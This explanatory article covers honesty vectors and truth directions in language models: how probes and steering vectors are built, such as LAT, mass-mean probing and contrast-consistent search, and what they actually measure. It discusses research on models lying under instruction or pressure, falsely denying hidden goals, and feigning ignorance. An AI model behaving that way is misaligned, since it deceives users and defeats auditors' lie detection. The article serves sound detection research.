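# Honesty vectors from instructions and truth directions from true and false statements in language models

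## What honesty vectors and truth directions are meant to measure

Honesty vectors and truth directions are patterns that researchers extract from the internal numbers of a large language model. To get an honesty vector, they compare the model under an instruction to be honest with the same model under an instruction to lie. To get a truth direction, they compare how the model processes true statements with how it processes false ones. People hope to use either one to detect lies or to push a model towards more candid answers. A pattern that marks sincerity need not be the same as one that marks true statements, because a speaker can be sincere but mistaken, or can try to lie and say something true by accident.

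### Activations, directions and scores

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The models in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) have between 28 and 64 layers. At each layer and each token position, the model computes a vector called an activation, typically a list of several thousand numbers. When the text is "Paris is in France", there is one activation at "France" after layer 10 and another after layer 11. Both are states of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Layer 11 reads the vector at "France" after layer 10, computes something from it and adds the result back in.

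A direction is a vector of the same length as an activation. Projecting an activation onto it means taking their dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results to give a single score. For example, with three entries instead of thousands, suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). If "Paris is in France" produces the activation (0.5, 2, −1), its score is 0.3 + 1.6 + 0 = 1.9. If "Paris is in Italy" produces (1, −1, 2), its score is −0.2. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) uses this dot product to score a model's activations against its vectors, including an honesty vector that several later teams rebuilt.

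A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to predict a label. A common choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of the label as σ(w·h + b). Here h is the activation, w is a direction learned in training, b is an offset, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Every linear probe has such a direction. Linear probes are appealing partly because they take little compute. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Lies* that a linear probe needs one dot product per response and might catch a lie that leaves no trace in the transcript.

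The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, if three true statements score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three false ones score 0.9, −0.5 and −1.2, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the score still carries information but ranks almost every pair backwards. Papers differ in which class they call positive. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use honest answers as the positive class, while Al Zami and colleagues use lies.

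While a probe only reads the activations, steering changes them by adding a multiple of the direction as the model generates text. Adding twice (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the "Italy" activation above gives (2.2, 0.6, 2), and the score rises from −0.2 to 1.8. A higher score doesn't guarantee that the model's words will change. In a test on a different concept, the pleasantness of described scenarios, Zou and colleagues found that the direction from logistic regression classified best but had little or no effect on the text when they added it.

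### Truthful, honest, and what a model believes

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty, a distinction Zou and colleagues later adopted. A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, while an honest system avoids asserting anything it does not believe. If a system says "It's a bird", we can check whether it is truthful by looking at the sky, but to check whether it is honest we have to find out what the system believed the object was.

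In their notation, a system is truthful if states(S) ⇒ true(S) for every statement S, honest if states(S) ⇒ believes(S), and undeluded if believes(S) ⇒ true(S). A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can make false statements.

A single statement can be honest but false, or dishonest but true. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that the capital of Australia is Sydney. When asked for the capital, it answers "Sydney", which is honest but false. When told to lie, it answers "Canberra", which is true but dishonest, since it contradicts what the model believes. Evans and colleagues hold that a *fully* truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest, but their claim concerns everything a system says, not single statements.

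They recommended truthfulness as the standard for regulators, largely because checking honesty requires a way to establish what an AI system believes. They also worried that if training rewards a false statement and punishes dishonesty, a system could satisfy both by coming to believe the statement. They suggested, among other longer-term remedies, something like a lie-detector test on a more transparent system. Honesty vectors and truth directions are attempts at something like such a test.

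A model's belief can also be estimated roughly from its answers. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. They ask a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions. Then they put the model under pressure to lie, for instance by having it write copy for someone who would profit from a falsehood. They score accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with the belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 and earlier, so the trend may not hold for current ones. Still, the two scores moved in opposite directions on the same questions, which is reason enough not to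 use a test of factual knowledge as a test of honesty.

A gap between a model's internals and its output is not enough to show dishonesty. Zou and colleagues inferred dishonesty from such a gap on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat got 29.9% right under the standard scoring, which takes the option the model assigns the highest probability, and up to 69.8% when a truthfulness direction was used to choose the options. They attributed the shortfall largely to the model knowingly giving answers that deviate from its internal concept of truth. But the same model got 59.2% when asked to rate each option's truthfulness in words. That closes nearly three quarters of the gap without using the model's internals, and some of the gap may be an artefact of the scoring. The 7-billion-parameter version provides better evidence of hidden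 knowledge, because the verbal rating barely helped (32.2% against 31.0%) while the direction reached 55 to 59%. Even there, a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it when it answers, so it doesn't establish that the model gives wrong answers knowingly.

Role-play makes it unclear whose belief counts. A model told "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" will assert that the Moon landing was filmed in a studio. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as a lie because it contradicts the model's default belief, which is what the ordinary assistant persona says consistently over five sampled answers when it has no incentive to lie. They chose this definition for a practical reason: the user reads the same falsehood either way. *Telling FIBS* (2026) gives some reason to consider the persona's belief instead.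 One of its test models has a hidden goal but also a separate persona for free-tier users, and the paper allows that this persona might "believe" its own denial of the goal. Either definition is a reasonable choice, but a detector built on one will seem faulty to someone who uses the other.

### Four things one score could track

Suppose a model sees an instruction to be honest or to lie, then a statement, then the question "Is that statement true?" A direction in its activations might track whether the statement is true. It might instead track the stance, meaning whether the model is playing an honest or a deceptive speaker, regardless of the statement. It might track the prescribed answer, which is the answer the instruction calls for (the true one for an honest speaker, the false one for a liar). Or it might track the word the model outputs. The last column below shows an imagined run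 in which the model disobeys once.

| Statement | Instruction | Sentence | Stance | Prescribed answer | Word emitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Be honest | True | Candid | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Italy | Be honest | False | Candid | No | No |
| Paris is in France | Lie | True | Deceptive | No | Yes (disobeys) |
| Paris is in Italy | Lie | False | Deceptive | Yes | Yes |

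Without the bottom two rows, the table contains only honest contexts. The sentence's truth, the prescribed answer and the emitted word then all divide the two statements in the same way, and stance does not vary. A probe trained on those rows would get identical training data whether the label was "true" or "prescribed answer", so its accuracy there cannot show which of the two it has learned. Jayabahu calls such complete agreement perfect aliasing. In the bottom two rows, truth and the prescribed answer are exact opposites. The prescribed answer and the emitted word differ only in the row with the disobedient answer.

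These labels are similar to the ones in a game that Jayabahu built. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker who identifies as an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The game also separates the answer's meaning from the symbol used to express it. The model replies in a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the code changes on every trial, so learning to predict a particular letter doesn't help a probe. In the Paris table, "Yes" is both the meaning and the symbol, so a direction could be tracking either.

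Researchers often write the statement directly into the model's reply instead of asking a question. The prescribed-answer column then becomes a compliance signal, which indicates whether the statement fits the current stance. "Paris is in Italy" complies with an instruction to lie, and "Paris is in France" complies with an instruction to be honest. The four rows follow the same pattern as before, with "complies" in place of "Yes".

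The label "honesty" or "truth" does not establish which column a vector measures, and neither does a high score on data where the columns agree. Scoring the vector on rows where they disagree can help. For example, we can use the two "lie" rows alone and compute the AUROC for ranking the true sentence above the false one. A pure truth score gets 1. A pure stance score gives both sentences the same value, so it gets 0.5. A score for the prescribed answer gets 0, and so does a score for the emitted word if the model always obeys. Distinguishing those last two requires trials on which the model fails to follow its instruction. Real directions may well be mixtures, in which case their AUROCs will fall between these values.

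Published papers differ on what these vectors and directions measure. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude that pairs of honest and dishonest instructions capture deceptive intent more than the content of what the model says, which roughly corresponds to the stance column. Von Klinski and colleagues found that many probes, including some trained on plain true and false statements, strongly track whether the model is following instructions.

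The "Sentence" column is also a simplification. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) cautions that truth probes probably capture an overlap between objective fact and widely accepted human belief, since models learn from text that people wrote. "Paris is in France" is both true and widely believed, so testing a probe on it can't show which of the two the probe detects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, and argue that a model contains some directions that cover many kinds of truth and others that cover only one.

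### What goes wrong with the wrong label

A lie detector should flag when a model contradicts its own belief, and none of the four columns measures exactly that. A direction that tracks truth as the model represents it comes close when the lie is a plain assertion, since stating a sentence that the model's own activations mark as false suggests a lie. It provides less evidence when the model lies by denying that it knows something, because the same denial is honest if the model really doesn't know. Al Zami and colleagues examined replies from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, that consisted of exactly the words "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies, because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and 112 were honest.

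A stance direction has the opposite weakness, since it could flag true statements by a deceptive character or a passage that is merely about deception. Zou and colleagues' lie detector reacted when the model discussed the consequences of lying, for example at the phrase "too high that it would raise suspicion". They took this as a sign that the vector corresponds to dishonest thought processes, but conceded that it complicates lie detection.

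Compliance may be the worst thing for an honesty probe to measure by mistake. A model that says "Paris is in Italy" when told to lie is following its instruction, so a compliance score would rate that lie the same as an honest "Paris is in France" and miss it. *Telling FIBS* tested probes on models deliberately given hidden goals, to see whether a probe could tell when a model was falsely denying its goal. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 on five of the eight models, which the paper takes as a sign that probes could be useful for auditing. An auditor who relies on such a score needs to know that it detects the false denial, and would still do so if the developer's instructions called for that denial.

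The labels "honesty vector" and "truth direction" imply different interventions for someone who wants candid answers. Steering a model towards candour should make it say what it believes, so a model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital will say "Sydney" with or without steering. The effect of steering along a truth direction is harder to predict. The experimenter adds the same vector whatever the statement is, which could make the model favour one answer in general without making it more accurate. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) spread their steering over many layers and improved honesty on the MASK benchmark in six of seven models, compared with no steering and with steering at a single layer. Because MASK compares a model's statements with its beliefs, the improvement is in candour, and a more candid model can still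 have false beliefs.

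## Building an honesty vector from honest and dishonest instructions

Zou and colleagues built their honesty vector by running a language model on the same sentence twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after one to be dishonest, and finding the direction along which the activations differed. They call the general procedure linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain imaging. The experimenter designs a task, records the language model's activations as it processes the task, and fits a linear model to them. Later teams kept the paired instructions but changed much of the rest of the procedure.

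### The paired prompts

LAT has one version for concepts, which the model can judge in a text, and another for functions, which the model carries out. To study a concept, such as the truthfulness of an answer, researchers prompt the model to judge it. To study a function, such as lying, they use an experimental prompt that requires the model to perform it and a reference prompt that doesn't. Zou and colleagues used chat models for functions because the method depends on the model following the prompt.

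For honesty, the reference prompt could have been neutral. They asked for dishonesty instead, to push the two sets of activations further apart. The user's message is one of these:

- "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world."
- "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world."

The experimenters then fill in the assistant's reply with a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", rather than having the model write one. They took these statements from the dataset used in Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023).

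The same true text follows both instructions, so any difference between the two runs must come from the instruction. In the earlier table about Paris, this corresponds to using only the two rows with "Paris is in France".

### From activations to a reading vector

Zou and colleagues cut each reply after every token and record the activation at the last remaining token. If every word is one token, the whale sentence has nine such beginnings: "The", "The blue", "The blue whale" and so on. Each one yields an activation under the honest instruction and another under the dishonest one. At a given layer, the two sets of activations are

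A⁺ = { Rep(M, T⁺(qᵢ, aᵢᵏ))[−1] : (qᵢ, aᵢ) ∈ S, 0 < k ≤ |aᵢ| }

A⁻ = { Rep(M, T⁻(qᵢ, aᵢᵏ))[−1] : (qᵢ, aᵢ) ∈ S, 0 < k ≤ |aᵢ| }

S is the set of examples, aᵢ is a reply of |aᵢ| tokens, and aᵢᵏ is that reply cut off after token k. T⁺ and T⁻ are the honest and dishonest templates. Rep returns the activations of the model M at all positions, and [−1] selects the last one. The general template also includes a task qᵢ, which the honesty prompts above leave empty. The stated reason for using every token is that the model has to engage the function each time it generates a token. One pass over the whole sentence gives all nine activations, because each token's activation in these models depends only on the text up to that token.

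Subtracting each dishonest activation from its honest counterpart then gives a difference dᵢ. Much of what the model computes about whales and mammals should cancel out, because both activations contain it.

Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. It first subtracts their average, which here would remove the average difference between the honest and dishonest runs that we want to find. Zou and colleagues therefore flip the sign of every other difference, so that PCA receives (−1)ⁱdᵢ.

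Suppose activations have just two entries, and four pairs give the differences (4, 1), (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, −1). The first entry responds to the instruction the same way each time, while the second depends on the sentence. The average is (4, 0). Without flipping, PCA subtracts this average, leaving (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1), so it returns the direction (0, 1), which is unrelated to honesty. Flipping the signs of the first and third differences gives (−4, −1), (4, 1), (−4, 1) and (4, −1). These average to zero and vary mostly in the first entry, so PCA returns (1, 0).

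Zou and colleagues call this first principal component the reading vector, v. The score of a new text x is the dot product

score(x) = Rep(M, x)ᵀ v

The method in the paper's appendix also normalises each difference before PCA, and normalises new activations with parameters from the training data. Between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough.

PCA can't distinguish v from −v, so Representation Engineering scores the training examples and chooses the sign that matches the labels. Here, the labels record only which instruction came before each reply. The paper describes LAT as unsupervised, but the honesty version also uses Azaria and Mitchell's labels to select the true statements.

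Each layer has one vector, which is used at every token position. A sensible way to choose a layer is to test which vector best classifies examples left out of training. For their lie detector, Zou and colleagues summed scores over the middle 20 layers, where they found that the vectors detected honesty best.

### What the accuracy of over 90% measures

The vector distinguished honest from dishonest instructions with over 90% accuracy on held-out examples. If those examples follow the training template, every sentence is true and appears under both instructions, so a score that depended only on the sentence's truth would be the same for both copies and do no better than chance. The result is therefore good evidence that the vector reflects the instruction, but it is no evidence that the vector can recognise a false statement.

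The accuracy also doesn't show that the vector can recognise a lie. In the dishonest runs, the reply is a true sentence that the model didn't write. A direction that only tracked the word "dishonest" in the prompt could get the same accuracy, because the model's attention mechanism can carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Zou and colleagues treat this kind of accuracy as evidence only of correlation. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, they would strengthen or suppress it and see what changes. To test whether it is necessary, they would remove it and measure any drop in performance. To test whether it is sufficient, they would remove the whole concept and then restore only that direction.

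### Principal component, mean difference or logistic regression

Once we have the pairs, the simplest alternative to PCA is to average the differences dᵢ. Call this average μ, and let Σ be the covariance matrix that describes how the differences scatter around it. Leaving the normalisation aside, the variance of the sign-flipped differences along a direction v of length 1 is approximately

(v · μ)² + vᵀΣv

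PCA finds the v that maximizes this sum. If the instruction has a large and consistent effect, the first term dominates and PCA returns roughly the direction of μ. If the differences scatter widely, the second term can pull v away from that direction. In the example above, the two entries contribute 16 and 1. If the second entry had switched between 5 and −5, it would have contributed 25, and PCA would have returned (0, 1), even though the average would still have been (4, 0).

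Zou and colleagues saw something similar when they applied LAT to question answering with few examples. A small fraction of runs did much worse than the rest, which they attributed to the first component picking up superficial features. They also compared these methods in a pleasantness test on Llama-2-Chat-13B. PCA did well at classifying, at changing the text and at lowering accuracy when they removed the direction, but the difference of means did best overall. They didn't repeat this comparison for honesty. Still, the difference of means seems the better default for an honesty vector, because PCA's main advantage is that it works when we don't know which member of a pair is which, and with paired instructions we always know.

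Both methods remain in use. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) takes the first principal component over activations from a "liar" template and a baseline template. If the baseline gives the model no role to play, that vector will also include the effects of role-play itself. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026), a method for steering several traits at once, uses the mean difference as the main axis for each trait. It adds a second axis, the first principal component of the differences after subtracting their average. In the original example, that second axis would be (0, 1), the direction PCA finds without flipping.

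*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the instructed-pairs probe. Natarajan and colleagues, who rebuilt it, describe placing a factual statement in the model's reply after an honest or a deceptive system prompt (a standing instruction given before the conversation). Their default prompts are almost the same as those in LAT, with "deceptive" in place of "dishonest". They record the activation at each token of the reply except the last five, and train a logistic regression to predict from each activation which prompt was used. In the notation used earlier, the output σ(w·h + b) is the predicted probability that activation h came from an honest run, and w is the honesty direction.

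LAT uses the differences within pairs, whereas this probe is trained on individual activations, including whatever they encode about whales. It can learn to ignore such irrelevant content because each fact appears equally often with both labels. The offset b also provides a threshold for a detector. Logistic regression is less promising for steering, judging by the pleasantness test.

### Which text to use and where to read it

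A vector built only from true statements could reflect either the stance the model was told to take or whether the text complies with the instruction, because the two change together. For example, by the end of "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", the sentence complies with the honest instruction and violates the dishonest one. Adding an equal number of false statements means that half of the sentences comply under each instruction, so compliance no longer predicts which instruction the model received.

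Dropping the last tokens is another way to weaken the compliance signal. At "The blue whale is the", the sentence is not yet true or false, so the cut removes the signal that a finished sentence does or doesn't fit its instruction. Some of the compliance signal may remain, because the model could already be predicting "largest" after one prompt and "smallest" after the other. Natarajan and colleagues explain the five-token cut as a way to stop the probe from detecting whether the stated fact is literally true. But truth alone couldn't have predicted the label, since the same statement follows both prompts.

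In their experiments, the choice of tokens accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in how well the probes detected deception. They tried the first five or ten tokens, all but the last five or ten, and the formatting tokens of the chat template. None of these options was designed to include the whole statement, so we can't tell from this figure whether leaving out part of the statement matters.

Ghasemi and colleagues avoid the issue by reading the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any statement that could comply with the instruction. But the vector then depends entirely on how the model processes the instruction, which makes it harder to argue that the vector captures anything about asserting a claim.

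The text does not have to be a statement of fact. For one steering experiment, Zou and colleagues used tasks and answers from Alpaca, a general dataset for training models to follow instructions. They added "Give a truthful answer" to one copy of each task and "Give an untruthful answer" to the other. They planned to test the vector on TruthfulQA, so they chose very different material to keep information about the test from leaking into the vector. This method also requires no truth labels, but "untruthful" has no obvious meaning for a task such as shortening a paragraph.

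All of these recipes can use fixed text, which keeps the words identical across a pair. But a model that reads a true sentence after an instruction to lie isn't lying. If the model writes its own replies, some may be actual lies, but the two halves of each pair will differ in wording and subject, and the vector can pick up those differences too. The model may also talk about its role instead of playing it. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) gives an example from OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open reasoning model. The model was given the phrase "Pretend you're a dishonest person" and asked whether to tell the boss a white lie. It agreed and wrote, "As a dishonest person, I might feel pressured" to offer a plausible excuse. A vector built from replies like this could end up representing the phrase "dishonest person" rather than dishonesty.

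A compromise is to write the reply in advance but choose one that fits the instruction. In *Representation Tuning*, Ackerman (2024) asked Llama-2-13b-chat whether a claim was true or false and supplied the answer as a letter. Ackerman paired the correct letter with the persona "Pretend that you are always honest, no matter what", and the wrong letter with "Pretend that you are dishonest when it serves you". Persona and correctness therefore change together at the letter, so a mean difference there could reflect either. But the vector Ackerman chose came from the seventh position from the end, before the letter. The wrong letters could not have influenced it, since later tokens can't affect earlier activations.

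Subtracting one persona prompt from the other may not cancel the effect of pretending, even though both LAT prompts begin with "Pretend". An honest person making statements about the world is close to how a chat model behaves by default, and a dishonest one is not, so some of the difference could come from playing an unusual character. A task instruction such as "Give an untruthful answer" involves no character, but it specifies what the answer should be like, so it comes closer to measuring the prescribed answer than the stance. Neither kind of prompt is clearly better, and a vector that looks the same under both would be more convincing than one from either alone.

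### How much the wording matters

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 instructed-pairs probes on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, the facts, the tokens and the layer. The choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varied, and the experiment covered only three layers of Gemma, but these limitations are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

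Some of their prompts described an identity ("You are an AI designed to be fundamentally truthful"), and others described a role or a particular kind of deception. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave similar scores, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97, but the probe for counterfeiting formed a separate group.

Ghasemi and colleagues compared the vectors using the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for exact opposites. They wrote five positive and five negative prompts for each of 13 traits, and averaged the cosines over all the places in the network where they read activations. The vectors for deception and dishonesty had a cosine of 0.76, or an angle of about 41 degrees. The vectors for honesty and dishonesty had a cosine of about −0.52, or 121 degrees, so they were not exact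 opposites.

The cosine would have been exactly −1 if the honesty prompts had used the same questions and simply swapped the positive and negative sides of the dishonesty prompts, since the swap only flips the sign of every difference. The wording probably explains most of the gap between the measured cosine and −1, and the choice of questions for each vector may also contribute. The deception prompt, for instance, asks for answers that "omit key facts" as well as false ones, so its vector may cover misleading omissions that a vector from a plain instruction to lie would not. In practice, subtracting a dishonesty vector is therefore not the same as adding an honesty vector.

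### Checking for a word or a role

A vector built from these prompts might represent the word "honest", or the fact that the model is playing a character, instead of honesty. The logit lens can help check for a word. It multiplies the vector by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for the next token, and the highest-scoring tokens give a rough idea of what the vector represents. Ackerman inspected honesty vectors this way at every layer and position before choosing which to test by steering. If the top tokens are "honest" and "honesty", the vector may be encoding a word. If they are missing, that is weaker evidence that it isn't, because later layers can transform the vector before it affects the output.

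A more direct check is to change the words but keep the meaning. A vector built from "honest" and "dishonest" should also separate "Give a truthful answer" from "Give an untruthful answer". This test is a bit easy, since "dishonest" and "untruthful" are both negated words and a direction for negation might pass it. Separating "Be straight with me" from "Mislead me" would be harder. Another check is to use the word "dishonest" in an instruction that asks for honesty, such as "Be honest, even when you write about dishonest people". The score should stay on the honest side.

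An even stricter test removes the instruction. Zou and colleagues instead gave the model an incentive to lie, and saw a clear contrast between an honest and a dishonest reply. But the honest reply was about copied homework and the dishonest one was about a killing, so the difference in topic may have contributed to the contrast.

To check whether their deception probes were responding to the model playing a role, Natarajan and colleagues built seven control probes from prompt pairs about behaviours that aren't deceptive, including joking and role-play. The control probes' scores grouped together, separately from the deception probes' scores, and the researchers take this as a sign that the deception directions are meaningful. The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because their default probe still flagged harmless fiction.

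A better version of this check would vary role and honesty separately. We could compare a truthful pirate with a lying pirate, and then with a truthful accountant. A vector for honesty should separate the two pirates and give the two truthful characters similar scores, while a vector for role-play would be more likely to do the reverse.

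## Building a truth direction from true and false statements

To build a truth direction, researchers do the reverse of what they do for an honesty vector: they vary whether the statement is true and keep the instruction fixed or leave it out. In the earlier table about Paris, this means comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Italy" under the honest instruction. The two sentences name different countries, so their activations also differ for reasons unrelated to truth, and researchers need many statements to average out those differences. To tell which activations came from true statements, they can use labels or look for a pattern that truth should produce even without labels.

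### Training a probe on every attention head

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, and labeled answers from TruthfulQA. This dataset has 817 questions, with an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers each. They paired each question with each of its answers, which gave them 5,918 pairs labeled true or false.

Li and colleagues took activations from attention heads instead of the residual stream. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens and adds its output to the residual stream. For each head, they recorded the output x at the last token of the answer and trained a logistic regression, σ(θ·x), to predict the label. They trained on four fifths of the pairs and tested on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best one, the 18th head in the 14th layer,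 reached 83.3% accuracy. A single probe on all the heads reached only 84.4%, so the best head alone contained almost all the information that a linear probe could use.

This gives one direction per head. To change the model's answers, the researchers selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each head's activations along its direction. Using the difference between the average true and average false activations as the direction worked better than using the probe's weight vector θ.

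The 83.3% is probably a slight overestimate. Li and colleagues describe splitting the pairs at random, so most questions in the test set would also have answers in the training set. A probe could then do well partly by recognising similar answers to the same question. They also used the same test pairs to pick the best head. Calling every answer false would score about 56%, because false answers are more common.

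The labels also affect what the direction represents. TruthfulQA is about common misconceptions, so the probe learns whatever separates misconceptions from their corrections. The reference answer to some questions is "I have no comment", so part of the direction could reflect caution instead of truth. Li and colleagues trained a second probe on the same head, forcing it to be perpendicular to the first, and it still did better than chance. A single direction therefore doesn't capture everything that distinguishes true answers from false ones, even within TruthfulQA.

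### Subtracting the averages

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wanted statements so simple that a model would almost certainly have learned whether they were true, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They defined truth as factuality and explicitly excluded compliance, so a reply that puts Paris in Egypt counts as false even if the prompt asked for a wrong answer. They chose the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.

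To find out where to take the activations from, Marks and Tegmark ran LLaMA-2-13B on "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and on the true version with "Toronto". They then reran the false sentence, replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the true run, and measured how much more likely the model became to label the statement TRUE. The activations that mattered were at the city's name, at the last word and full stop of the statement, and where the model gives its answer. Marks and Tegmark took activations at the full stop, in layer 15, because the activation at the last word sometimes reflects mainly which word it is.

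Their recipe, mass-mean probing, needs no training. If μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones, the direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

and the probe is σ(θᵀx), after centring the data. For classifying new statements of the same kind, they recommend a corrected version:

σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class average. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons other than truth. This is linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method from the 1930s.

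Suppose activations have two entries, the difference of means is θ = (2, 0), and the covariance matrix is

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Truth only affects the first entry. But the two entries also tend to rise and fall together for some other reason, which could be how familiar the topic is. The corrected direction is

Σ⁻¹θ = (1/0.36) × (2, −1.6) ≈ (5.56, −4.44)

which is 39 degrees away from (2, 0).

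The correction helps because a statement's truth and the familiarity of its topic can both raise the first entry. Familiarity also raises the second entry, so subtracting 0.8 times the second entry from the first removes much of familiarity's effect. The gap between the true and false averages stays at 2, while the standard deviation within each class falls from 1 to 0.6. If the values in each class are normally distributed, accuracy rises from about 84% to about 95%.

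### Why the better classifier can be the worse vector to add

Adding (2, 0) to the average false activation gives exactly the average true activation. If we instead add the corrected direction, scaled to change the corrected probe's output by the same amount, the vector we add is about (1.22, −0.98). This moves the first entry only 61% of the way from false to true. It also lowers the second entry, which has the same average for true and false statements. If later layers use the first entry to determine truth, they receive a weaker signal along with an unrelated disturbance. The second entry helps a classifier only by cancelling noise, so there is no reason to change it when we want the model to treat a statement as true.

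Logistic regression has the same problem. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the corrected direction, Σ⁻¹θ, when data are unlimited and both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance.

They also tested this on real models. They learned directions from statements about cities, then added them while the model judged whether false statements about Spanish words were true. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model calls the false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference of means scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction only 0.13, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. The difference of means therefore seems the safer choice for steering, but its advantage may be small in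 some models.

A direction can also have a large effect without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark built another direction from ordinary text that made no factual claims, comparing passages that ended in a likely token with passages that ended in an unlikely one. The difference of means between the two sets scored 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model, almost as high as the direction from true and false statements about cities. But probes built from this text did worse than chance at recognising truth on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Truth and probability are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements (r = 0.95), which may explain part of the effect, but Marks and Tegmark list the result as unexplained.

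### Contrast-consistent search

If we want to learn what a model knows about questions that people can't answer, we can't rely on people to label statements as true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which doesn't need labels. CCS looks for a direction that satisfies the logical constraint that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

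The method starts by turning each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". It then records the model's activation for each text, written φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). These activations differ consistently for two reasons: the texts end in different words, and only one text is true.

A direction that merely detected the word "Yes" would satisfy the constraint perfectly, because it would give every x⁺ a probability of 1 and every x⁻ a probability of 0. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalise the two groups separately, subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every φ(x⁺) and the average "No" activation from every φ(x⁻). As a result, the two groups no longer form separate clusters. They then fit a probe p = σ(θ·φ + b) to the normalised activations by minimising the sum of two terms, averaged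 over all pairs:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that always answers 0.5 minimises it. The confidence term adds a penalty of 0.25 for that answer, because it is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero. A probe that gives 0 to everything minimises the confidence term, but the consistency term adds a penalty of 1. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 has a consistency penalty of 0.01 and a confidence penalty of 0.04, a total of 0.05.

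To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), since both estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes". But the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means true. If a probe gives 0.9 for x⁺ and 0.1 for x⁻, reversing the signs of θ and b gives 0.1 and 0.9 with the same loss. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test set and kept the higher accuracy, so they used labels for this one choice. They suggest that conjunctions could determine the sign without labels. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" gives a false statement, so the combination should fall on the false side.

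Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on labels. CCS therefore recovered useful information, but much less than logistic regression did. All five models are older and smaller than current ones.

The beliefs of a character in the text can also satisfy the constraint, so CCS may find those instead of truth. The confidence term also assumes that the model has a definite answer to every question. A model may have no information about an obscure town, yet CCS still rewards a probe for confidently classifying a statement about it as true or false. Labelled probes with two classes have a similar problem. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) criticise the assumptions behind existing probes of this kind and propose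 one with more than two classes.

### Asking about truthfulness with LAT

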